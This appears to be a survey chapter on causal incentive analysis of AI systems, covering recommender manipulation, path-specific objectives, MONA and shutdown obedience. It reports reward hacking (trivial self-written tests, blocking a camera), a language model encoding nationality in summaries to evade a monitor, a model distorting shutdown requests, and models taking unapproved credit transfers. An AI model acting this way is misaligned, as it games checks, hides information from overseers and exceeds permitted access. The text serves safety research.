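| Soothing | 0.45 | 0% | 0.45 | 0.39 |

A recommender judged against the fixed ideal tries to undo the influence of the news. Carey considers this appropriate when designers know how the variable should behave, for example when they want a recommender to suppress content from people trying to radicalise its users. But the same objective would reward a system for preventing people from changing their minds for good reasons. A recommender judged against the apolitical post lets the news have its effect, and would even be penalised for calming people whom the news would otherwise have polarised.

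The apolitical baseline is also harder to measure, because no one can observe what a user who saw one post would have thought after seeing another. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Experiments can estimate both distributions, but the comparison can miss changes that cancel out. If half of all users start out polarised, and a post depolarises them and polarises the other half, the distribution stays the same and the penalty is zero, even though the post has changed every user's opinion.

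## Redesigning the objective to remove a control incentive

Penalising polarisation gives the recommender a new incentive to control its users' opinions, so designers who want to remove any such incentive need a different approach. An instrumental control incentive requires a path from the decision through the variable to a utility, and designers can break that path on either side of the variable. It is hard to remove the system's influence on opinion while it still chooses what people read, but designers can leave that influence in place and stop opinion from affecting the recommender's utility.

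### Paying for the clicks of an unchanged user

Everitt and colleagues propose paying the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's preferences, which describes her as she was before the recommender chose a post. In the running example, that user is calm:

| Post | Reward for actual clicks | Reward for a calm user's predicted clicks |
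|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Apolitical | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The recommender now switches to the apolitical post. Nobody becomes polarised, and the true click probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Better training cannot recover the lost clicks, since they came from polarising people. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it keeps looking for posts that suit the user.

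The redesign does not always change what the recommender does. If calm users click on political posts with probability 0.6, the political post scores 0.6 under the new objective and the apolitical one scores 0.5, so the recommender still shows the political post and polarises everyone. With only two posts and no ties, the new objective changes the choice exactly when the recommender had subtractive intent to polarise, because both require the political post to score lower than the apolitical one once its effect on opinion is removed.

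### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. Let $Z$ be the variable to protect and $\bar d$ a default decision. An ordinary agent maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$. An agent with a *path-specific objective* maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\bar d}}],$$

which is the nested counterfactual from the definition of an instrumental control incentive, with the default as the alternative decision.

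To apply the method, a designer chooses a default decision and predicts how $Z$ would develop under it. The training process then scores each candidate decision with $Z$ held at the predicted values. If the task has several steps, the designer must also assume a policy for the later ones. With the apolitical post as the default, the recommender maximises the natural direct effect instead of the total effect. The natural direct effect of the political post is −0.1.

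The choice of default matters a great deal. If it were the political post, the objective would hold opinion fixed at "polarised". The political post would score 0.8 and the apolitical one 0.3, so the recommender would polarise everyone without any control incentive on opinion. If the default were whatever the recommender currently does, the recommender would keep showing whichever post it had started showing. Farquhar and colleagues require that the predicted values not depend on the agent's decision, because that dependence would bring the control incentive back. They also rule out dependence on the agent's current policy, because the usual guarantees that training converges would then no longer apply.

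They suggest three ways to predict $Z$. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy. A designer who cannot do that can write a rule for how $Z$ usually changes, or freeze $Z$ at its present value. Everitt and colleagues' recommender uses a frozen value, and so does an older proposal for preventing *reward tampering*. An agent tampers with its reward when it alters the function that computes it. If the present reward function scores all future states, the agent gains nothing by rewriting it.

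### Delicate variables and stability

The method is meant for variables that Farquhar and colleagues call *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for them and deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. A user's political views are an example, since designers may have no ethical way to rank them. The difficulty can also be legal, as when the law forbids a trader to move an asset's price on purpose. A penalty for altering a system's own reward function is hard to enforce, because the altered function may no longer include the penalty.

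Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this requirement to the difference between safety and security in computing. A website that makes users type out a phrase before deleting a project prevents accidents, but it does not stop someone who wants to delete the project. Path-specific objectives suit variables that are protected against accidents in this way, because the objectives remove deliberate influence on the variable but do not prevent accidental harm.

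Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability. In the running example, opinion is unstable because a political post polarises its reader whatever the reason for showing it. The redesign works there only because the apolitical post happens to score higher under the new objective.

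Unlike an impact measure, a path-specific objective is not designed to keep the variable near a baseline. Carey sees this as an advantage when users' preferences change because they discover new interests.

### Two experiments

In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest test, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective that holds the person's position at its present value takes the long path, because its objective treats the short path as blocked even after a push.

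The researchers also made the second agent act at random one step in ten, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. It then took the short path. The last column of the table subtracts 11 for each push, a correction that neither agent received in training:

| Agent | Average reward | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | 1.43 | 0.9 |

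The path-specific agent responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it, so it also has no incentive to help the person out of the river, even though many designers would want it to. The example is also easier than the intended uses, because a designer could simply have penalised pushing.

The other experiment reuses a simulated recommender from David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, who in 2020 gave an early demonstration that learning systems can come to change the population they are tested on. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Several neural networks learn to recommend articles, and every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. A network does better in this competition if its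 users have become easy to predict. Over time, the recommenders attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

Krueger and colleagues moved the networks between groups of users so that a network would not benefit from the changes it had caused in its users. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each network returns to the same group after a fixed number of steps, which weakens the incentive without removing it. They instead changed the score used to decide which networks to copy. They treated preferences as delicate and computed the score as though preferences had stayed at their starting values, had followed a simple rule, or had developed under random recommendations. They did not treat loyalty as delicate because they considered it fair to win loyalty with good service.

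Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed preference drift by similar amounts. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Moving the networks between groups reduced drift at first but eventually made the recommendations more accurate, which increased drift.

None of the methods stopped preferences from drifting. Even random recommendations changed them, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender also causes drift by showing each user the same topics more often. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the incentive added to the drift, and it shows how much drift can remain in an unstable system after the incentive is removed.

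### Estimating what users would have clicked

In a simulator, designers can hold a user's preferences fixed and rerun the same events. With real users, they have to estimate what someone would have clicked if the recommender had not changed her preferences. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally cannot identify such effects in tasks with more than one step.

Everitt and colleagues warn that the user model must not reflect changes of opinion caused by earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if shown alone. This removes the influence of earlier posts but not that of the post itself. In the running example, a political post polarises its reader before she decides whether to click, so she clicks with probability 0.8 even when the post is shown alone. A model trained on such data would predict 0.8, and the redesigned recommender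 would still polarise people.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises a version of this objection. Its method adds a node for each variable's *mechanism*, the function that produces its value, and tests whether the agent would adopt a different policy if that mechanism changed. Suppose the developers train the user model on past clicks, and political posts then stop polarising people. The click rate for political posts falls to 0.4, the retrained model predicts 0.4, and the recommender switches to apolitical posts. The recommender's policy therefore depends on how posts change opinions, which is a sign of goal-directed influence.

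The redesigned diagram is the same whether the user model describes calm users or merely summarises past clicks. *Discovering Agents* concludes that this casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis and its applications, although it grants that Everitt and colleagues probably had a different kind of user model in mind. The criterion itself still holds. Once the model is fixed, a post's effect on the present user's opinion does not change her predicted clicks, so there is no instrumental control incentive on her opinion. This offers little reassurance, however, if the model has already learned from users whom earlier posts polarised.

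Carey's version of the redesign explicitly rewards the recommender for the clicks that users would give if they had viewed inert posts, which don't change their preferences. He acknowledges that nobody can observe these hypothetical clicks, but points to 2022 work by Micah Carroll and colleagues showing that, under one set of natural assumptions, developers can infer them from ordinary interactions. Their method treats the user's opinion as a hidden variable and estimates it from gradual shifts in her behaviour over a long sequence of interactions.

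The problem is easier when a user's opinion changes gradually. If each political post moves her only slightly, her early clicks reflect something close to her original opinion, and her later clicks reflect a changed one. The logs then contain combinations of post and opinion that are missing from the toy recommender's logs. If a single post polarises her, there is no gradual shift to learn from.

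### When another variable stands in for opinion

A model that explicitly includes the user's opinion can still give the wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman with observing that an agent may systematically influence a delicate variable without any incentive to do so, if that variable carries information about the utility.

Suppose political posts also teach users who the leading politicians are. In the logs, everyone who read a political post is both polarised and informed, and everyone else is neither. One prediction model could attribute the higher click rate to polarisation and another to knowledge, and both would fit the data perfectly. The designers then use the model to predict the click rate of a user who has read a political post but has not become polarised. The first model predicts 0.5, and the political post loses its advantage. The second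 predicts 0.8, because the user is still informed, so the recommender continues to polarise people.

The designers could hold knowledge at its original value too. But a third model, which also fits the data, might attribute the clicks to the political content of the post itself. Holding more variables fixed also leaves the recommender with fewer ways to earn its reward. If they held everything fixed, all posts would score the same, and the recommender could do no better than choosing at random.

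More data may not help if the missing combination is rare. Suppose only one in a thousand readers of political posts stays calm, and most of those who do are journalists who click on everything. The model would then base its predictions for all users on the habits of journalists. The diagram would also need a node for occupation, because occupation affects both opinion and clicks.

A defender of the redesign can accept all this and still claim a benefit. The arrow from post to opinion always indicated possible side effects. If its predictions are accurate, the redesigned agent is indifferent to how opinions change, so it will not give up clicks now to create a taste it can exploit later.

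For example, suppose a recommender queues three videos on one subject, and the user sees the next video only if she clicked on the one before. She clicks on each gardening video with probability 0.5. She clicks on a first conspiracy video with probability 0.4, but after watching one she always clicks on the next.

| Queue | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
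| Gardening | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Conspiracy | 1.2 | 0.624 |

A recommender rewarded for actual clicks chooses the conspiracy videos, while the redesigned one chooses gardening. The redesign only helps if the first conspiracy video is less attractive to the user than the gardening one. If she clicked on it with probability 0.6 from the start, the conspiracy queue would score 1.176 even with her original tastes, and both recommenders would choose it. Armstrong and Gorman's objection therefore shows that removing the incentive does not guarantee safety, but the redesign can still prevent one common form of manipulation.

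### Replacing future reward with approval

A path-specific objective requires designers to specify which variable is delicate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) treats everything that happens after the agent's current step as delicate. It aims to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. It is especially concerned with hacks that take several steps, since an early action can undermine the checks on a later one.

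Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the reward for its present action plus the rewards it expects later. MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", drops the later rewards. In state $s_i$, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action will be later, without seeing what it actually leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

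Farquhar and colleagues use the instrumental control criterion to compare the two methods. In their diagram, an action $a_i$ affects the state $s_i$, which affects the reward $r_i$ and the next state. An ordinary agent's total reward includes every later reward $r_j$, so there is a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

By the theorem, the ordinary agent can have a control incentive on any state or reward from step $i$ onwards, although its diagram does not guarantee these incentives in a particular task. A MONA agent can have one only on $s_i$, the immediate reward and the approval, because later rewards are not utilities of the present action. This restriction holds in every task with the MONA agent's diagram.

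Because the agent has an incentive to control approval, it may gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good, and it may still learn a one-step hack, such as flattering a user.

MONA also limits what an agent can learn. If the approval equals the future reward that an expert would expect to earn after the action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If it equals what an optimal policy would earn, the agent is optimal, but real overseers fall short of this. MONA's designers doubt that it could have produced the 37th move in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, because the move's value surprised the experts. In 2025 they advised developers to rely on monitoring for current systems and to keep MONA for cases where they cannot tolerate even a few hidden failures.

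#### Writing tests and blocking a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In each, both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

In one environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned the input unchanged. It earned high rewards but did badly on separate, thorough tests, on which the MONA model did better despite earning less reward. The result held across ten runs of each method. However, the researchers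 had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

In another environment, an agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent, given accurate approval, pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to finish the task reliably, but with a suitable planning horizon they could often perform well without blocking the camera.

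MONA might have worked only because its agents never discovered that they could block the camera. To check, the researchers started one agent from a policy that always blocked it, and MONA training removed this behavior.

#### Loan applications and nationality

The third environment includes a sensitive attribute, nationality. The researchers generated loan applications at random and labelled each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise. They reversed a random 30% of the labels, then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Decisions based on finances alone can therefore match at most 70% of the labels, while decisions based on nationality can match all of them.

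Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised each application, then accepted or rejected the applicant after seeing only that summary. A second copy of the model monitored the summaries and penalised any direct or indirect reference to nationality. Each decision earned a reward of 1 if it matched the label and −1 if it did not, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
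|---|---|---|
| Average reward for decisions | Above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Monitor's penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing the stated nationality | Reward falls sharply | Almost none |

The ordinary model's summaries had come to convey nationality in ways the monitor missed. For the causal evidence in the last row, the researchers changed the nationality in each application, kept everything else the same, including the correct label, and reran the model. The results cover five runs of each method.

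The diagram contains the path nationality → application → summary → decision. Knowing nationality would let the deciding step raise the average reward from 0.4 to 1. Ordinary training also rewards the step that writes the summary for that gain, so every policy with the highest total reward must respond to nationality. Under MONA, the summary step is rewarded only with the monitor's score. This removes its incentive to pass nationality on, but the deciding step would still gain by using nationality if the summary still revealed it.

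Two details affect how much the experiment shows. The monitor's score did not reward usefulness, so a blank page would have scored just as well. The MONA model presumably kept writing informative summaries because it already did so before training. The monitor also mattered less than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, which rewarded references to nationality, yet the ordinary model still conveyed nationality without mentioning it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

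A model that decides on finances alone accepts 70% of Welsh applicants and 30% of English ones, because the labels link nationality to finances. Its decisions are counterfactually fair, since changing an applicant's nationality would not change them, but they violate demographic parity. This can happen when an attribute has a cause in the model, which here is the label.

#### Approval that depends on outcomes

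MONA's protection depends on how the overseer determines approval. In another version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and based approval on whether the copy's decision matched the label. Nationality began to affect the decisions again. The new approval restored a path from the summary through the copy's decision to the reward, and the model learned to write summaries that steered the copy.

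A similar failure could occur without simulation. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market about how well each summary will work. Traders who noticed hidden signs of nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing the reason for the prediction. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers usually predict an action's usefulness themselves, without observing what the agent does next. Such an overseer may still approve a bad summary by mistake, but the agent gains nothing from hidden signals whose usefulness the overseer cannot see.

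## Agents that make several decisions

The criterion for instrumental control incentives covers agents that make a single decision, but MONA and ordinary training both produce agents that make many. Such an agent's incentives at one decision can depend on its policy at the others.

### The combination lock

Carey illustrates this with a combination lock whose code is 9, 9. An agent enters two digits and scores 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If the first digit is 9, the second determines whether the lock opens, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so the agent has no such incentive.

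To look for an incentive at one decision, Carey fixes the agent's policy at all the others. This turns the other decisions into ordinary variables and leaves a model with one decision, where the usual definitions apply. Since the result can vary with the policy, he defines four versions of each incentive:

- *A-pre-optimal*: the incentive is present under every policy.
- *A-optimal*: it is present under every optimal policy.
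- *E-optimal*: it is present under at least one optimal policy.
- *E-pre-optimal*: it is present under at least one policy, optimal or not.

Each version implies the ones below it. The original lock has the A-optimal version, because the only optimal policy enters 9, 9, but not the A-pre-optimal one, because a policy that starts with 8 removes the incentive. Changing what the agent is paid for gives an example of each:

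| Agent's score | Strongest version on the second digit |
|---|---|
| 1 if the second digit is 9 | A-pre-optimal |
| 1 if both digits are 9 | A-optimal |
| 1 if both digits are 9 or the first is 0 | E-optimal |
| 1 if both digits are 9, 2 if the first is 0 | E-pre-optimal |

In the third row, the agent can either enter 9, 9 or start with 0, after which the second digit doesn't matter. In the last row, only starting with 0 is optimal.

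The two optimal versions suit a fully trained system, while the pre-optimal ones also apply to a system that is still learning. Suppose a half-trained agent always enters 8, 8. It has no instrumental control incentive on either digit, because changing only one leaves the lock shut. An auditor who examined its decisions one at a time under its current policy would find no such incentive, although the agent could open the lock by changing both digits.

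The single-decision criteria can still rule out all four versions. Each version requires the incentive to be present under at least one policy. Fixing a policy at the other decisions replaces them with variables whose functions the policy sets, so if the resulting diagram does not admit the incentive, no policy can produce it. Farquhar and colleagues can therefore treat MONA's actions separately when they rule out control incentives on later states. If the diagram does admit the incentive, some model has the E-pre-optimal version, but the stronger versions may still be impossible.

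### Useful observations and solubility

An agent that loses an observation at one decision can compensate by changing its policy at the others. This makes it harder to tell from a diagram which observations are useful, and researchers have a complete criterion for this only for agents that forget nothing important.

An agent has *perfect recall* if, at each decision, it knows all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when it made them. Van Merwijk and colleagues use a weaker condition, *solubility*. A soluble diagram lets the agent forget things, as long as it can still choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. To test for solubility, we give each decision $D^i$ an extra parent $\Pi^i$, which represents the rule the agent follows there. The diagram is soluble if some ordering of the decisions satisfies, for every $i$,

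$$\Pi^{<i} \perp \mathbf{U}^{D^i} \mid \mathbf{Pa}^{D^i} \cup \{D^i\},$$

where $\Pi^{<i}$ contains the rules for earlier decisions and $\mathbf{U}^{D^i}$ contains the utilities downstream of $D^i$.

If the agent enters the lock's second digit without knowing the first, the path from the first decision's rule, through the first digit, to the score is open, so the diagram is insoluble. If the agent can see the first digit, that observation blocks the path and the diagram is soluble. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a related idea, *strategic reliance*, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced for games. Decision A relies on decision B if changing the policy at B can make an optimal rule for A stop being optimal. In the lock, for example, "enter 5" is an optimal rule for the second digit if the first is 8, but not if the first is 9.

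To apply the criterion to a soluble diagram, we delete non-requisite observations one at a time and retest after each deletion, because removing one can make another non-requisite. The order of deletion does not affect the final diagram, which is again called the minimal reduction. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that a soluble diagram allows an observed ordinary variable to be material for a decision if and only if the arrow from the variable to the decision remains in the minimal reduction.

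The hard part of the proof is stopping a later decision from making up for a missing observation. Suppose an agent sees a coin at both of its decisions and scores 1 if its second decision matches the coin. The agent can ignore the coin at the first decision. The proof therefore gives the second decision a task that depends on the first decision.

For example, suppose two boxes, numbered 0 and 1, each contain a random bit, and the coin also shows 0 or 1. At its first decision, the agent opens a box. At its second, it names a box and says which bit is inside. It scores one point if the box it names matches the coin and another if it is right about the bit. An agent that sees the coin first can open the matching box and score 2 every time. An agent that sees the coin only after opening a box opens the wrong one half the time. In those cases, its best option is to name the matching box and guess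 the bit, which scores 1.5 on average, so its overall average falls to 1.75. For longer chains of decisions, the proof adds more tasks of this kind and works backwards from the last decision.

The theorem does not cover an agent's memory of its own earlier decisions. Suppose an agent scores 1 if its two decisions match. The first decision passes the graphical test as an observation for the second, but remembering it has no value, because the agent can plan to choose the same option both times.

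### Notes to itself

Remembering an earlier decision can be useful if that decision carries information the agent no longer has. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin when it makes its first decision. When it makes its second, it sees only its first decision, and it scores 1 if the second matches the coin. The agent can score 1 every time by copying the coin and then copying its first decision. If it could not see its first decision, it would average 0.5.

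The first decision serves as a note the agent leaves for itself. The diagram is insoluble because a note of 1 could mean either heads or tails, depending on the rule the agent followed when writing it.

Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 paper contains a stronger test for insoluble diagrams, but it was unclear whether that test was complete. Carey and colleagues made progress on this question by proving that every observation can be material in a wide class of diagrams. In these diagrams, each decision can affect the score and each observation is requisite. Roughly speaking, each observation must also give the agent information about the score that it could not get from its other decisions and their inputs.

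Outside this class, the agent may be able to pass information to its later decisions in unexpected ways. For one diagram, Carey and colleagues built a model where an observation raises the best score from at most 10.95 to 10.99. They did this partly by adding noise to another variable that would have revealed the same bit. When they added two more decisions to the diagram, the agent could score 11 without the observation. It could make the new decisions agree if the bit was 0 and differ if it was 1, and a later decision could recover the bit by comparing them. Carey and colleagues concluded that a complete criterion would require new ideas.

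An agent may also have decisions that it does not need. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* lists 15 ways to choose what an agent controls and observes in one small diagram. Only three are not dominated by another, and one of those three includes an action and an observation that add nothing.

More recently, *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) examines how much information can be worth and how hard that is to compute. It studies decision trees, which list the possible sequences of events and their probabilities. It defines the value of information as the largest ratio, across all non-negative payoffs the outcomes could have, between the best score with the information and the best score without it. In the example of the coin and the note, remembering the first decision doubles the best score, from 0.5 to 1.

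This ratio equals the largest *fractional chromatic number* of a set of graphs. Each graph links two outcomes if reaching them requires different actions in situations the less informed agent cannot tell apart, and its fractional chromatic number is roughly the number of groups needed to keep linked outcomes apart. For an agent with perfect recall, deciding whether learning everything else could raise the score by a given ratio is NP-complete. For an agent that forgets, the corresponding question about memory is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. These results do not supply the missing graphical criterion, which would have to work without using the probabilities.

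### Obeying a shutdown request

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use two decisions to model an agent that might resist being shut down. A chatbot talks to a person who either values the conversation ($L=1$) or would be better off without it ($L=0$), with equal probability. The chatbot first decides whether to respect the person's request ($M=0$) or distort it ($M=1$). It then sees the request, $H$, which is 1 for "continue" and 0 for "shut down", and decides whether to keep running ($S=1$) or shut down ($S=0$). The request and the person's utility are

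$$H = M \oplus L, \qquad U = S(2L-1),$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The person's utility is 0 if the chatbot shuts down. If it keeps running, their utility is 1 if they value the conversation and −1 if they do not.

A chatbot that respects the request and obeys it runs exactly when the person values the conversation, which gives an expected utility of 1/2. A chatbot that distorts the request and then does the opposite also gives 1/2, because the two reversals cancel. The last two columns of the table use conditions defined below:

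| Request | Reaction | Expected utility | Obedient agent | Vigilant person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Obey | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Distort | Obey | −1/2 | Yes | No |
| Respect | Invert | −1/2 | No | Yes |
| Distort | Invert | 1/2 | No | Yes |

If the chatbot's objective is to maximise the person's utility, the policies in the first and last rows are both optimal. The chatbot responds to the request under both policies, so there is an A-optimal response incentive on the request, even though one policy follows the request and the other does the opposite.

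Carey and Everitt define three conditions that together give a stronger guarantee:

- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down with certainty whenever the request is to shut down, so $P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$. This includes requests that the person would never ordinarily make.
- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would be worse off on average if the agent carried on than if it shut down. The agent's policy must ensure that this always holds.
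- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would not leave the person below a neutral level of utility on average, so $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

If a policy meets all three conditions, the person's expected utility is at least 0. When carrying on would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the person gets the utility of shutdown. In every other situation, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. The person's expected utility is therefore at least as high as it would be if the agent always shut down, which caution ensures is at least 0.

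All four policies in the table are cautious because shutdown always gives 0. The second policy shows why obedience is not enough, since the agent obeys a request it has corrupted. In the last row, the person counts as vigilant because the chatbot already shuts down whenever its conversation would do harm, so they never need to ask it to.

Caution prevents the agent from making itself indispensable. Without caution, the agent could make the person's utility −3 if it keeps running and −10 if it shuts down. A vigilant person would then leave it running, so the agent would never have to disobey, but the person would still be worse off than at the neutral level.

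Distorting and inverting gives the person the same expected utility as respecting and obeying, but leaves them with less control. Carey and Everitt calculate that if the person came to care only about being obeyed, distorting and inverting would give them a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to *non-obstruction*. A non-obstructive policy does at least as well as shutdown under every change in the person's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance.

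Removing the agent's incentive to influence the request does not ensure vigilance. Two earlier proposals remove this instrumental control incentive. *Utility indifference* compensates the agent for being shut down. *Causal indifference* is a path-specific objective under which the agent plans for both possible requests as though it could not affect which one it gets. But in the chatbot model, distortion affects only the request, so an indifferent agent has no reason to avoid it. The agent might distort the request and then obey it, which gives the person −1/2.

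Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises an objective subject to the three conditions. But two of these, vigilance and caution, depend on the person's true utility, and a designer who knew that utility could build an agent to maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. The conditions also allow some manipulation if the agent does enough good to outweigh it. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating the person into giving it more computing power.

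### Other agents that respond strategically

The shutdown model treats the person's request as a fixed function of their values and the chatbot's first decision. But a person who learned that the chatbot inverted requests might start asking for the opposite of what they wanted. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends causal influence diagrams to cover such responses by giving each agent its own decisions and utilities. The paper usually assumes a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game may have several equilibria, so an incentive can be present in some and absent in others.

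*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) gives the example of a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire the worker, seeing only whether the worker has a degree. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, while getting the job adds 5 for either. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one.

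Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, nobody studies and the firm hires everyone, with or without a degree. In another, everybody studies and the firm hires only graduates. The worker has an instrumental control incentive on the hiring decision in the second equilibrium but not in the first.

The effect of an intervention also depends on who knows about it. Suppose that, in the second equilibrium, an intervention makes every worker lazy. If the agents have already fixed their policies, the firm keeps hiring graduates and loses 2 on each. If they know about the intervention before choosing their policies, the firm hires nobody and nobody studies. Hammond and colleagues consider interventions that all or none of the agents know about in advance, and Mishra and colleagues allow interventions that only some agents know about.

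An agent on its own can always ignore what it remembers, but Berker and colleagues note that extra memory can hurt an agent in a two-player game.

Carey expects strategic behaviour to change the graphical criteria in both directions, but leaves the full analysis to future work. Equilibrium restricts how other agents can behave, so it may rule out incentives that a single-agent diagram allows. But if other agents learn an agent's policy and respond to it, the policy can have effects that do not follow the diagram's arrows.

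For example, suppose that only 20% of workers are hard-working. If the firm can't commit to a policy in advance, it loses an average of 0.2 per applicant in every equilibrium. Suppose instead that it credibly announces that it will hire 30% of graduates and nobody else. Studying is then worth 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 to a hard worker and 0.3 × 5 − 2 = −0.5 to a lazy one, so only hard workers study. The firm gains an average of 0.2 × (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1) = 0.04 per applicant. Because the hiring decision comes after the worker's choice to study, the single-agent criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on that choice, but the firm still benefits from announcing a policy that changes it.

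## Whether trained systems behave as the criteria predict

All of these results, for one decision or several, assume that the analyst has drawn the model correctly and that the agent's policy is optimal in it. Training does not guarantee an optimal policy, and the analyst may lack the knowledge needed to draw the model. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour, one that assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

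Poor training matters most for response incentives, because a badly trained system may still respond to a variable even when the diagram rules out a response incentive. When a diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive, it does so for every policy.

This can easily happen with the grade predictor. Suppose its developers have records of only three past applicants for each combination of school and gender, and the predictor copies the majority grade in each group. If one applicant in ten gets a grade that is unusual for their school, each group has a 2.8% chance that most of its records show the unusual grade. The predictor then has about an 11% chance of treating men and women from the same school differently, even though the optimal policy ignores gender. With eleven applicants in each group, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

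### Shortcuts that language models take

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether large language models act on incentives in their surroundings at all. They gave ten models seven office tasks in a simulated computer workspace, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to stop a cloud service from slowing down for lack of budget. It could scale services back and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

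The researchers ran every task under eight conditions, three times per model, which gave 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The reported differences between conditions imply these counts:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
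| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and a threat to the model's existence | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Suppose an analyst treats task completion as the model's score. In the baseline, some optimal policy completes the task by the official procedure and leaves the other team's credits alone, so there is no instrumental control incentive on those credits. Blocking the official procedure creates one, because every optimal policy must then take the credits. Making the shortcut useless breaks the path from the credits to the score. The models' behaviour changed in the direction this analysis predicts. The comparison between the useful and useless shortcuts is especially informative because both were permitted and only their usefulness differed.

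The analysis does much worse at predicting how often models take the shortcut. With the official procedure blocked, an agent that cared only about completing the task would always take the shortcut, but the models took it in 18% of runs. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 may have been pursuing an objective that gives weight to the rules, or it may have been pursuing completion badly. Its behaviour alone is not enough to tell which, so an analyst should not assume that the goal stated in a prompt is the utility in the diagram.

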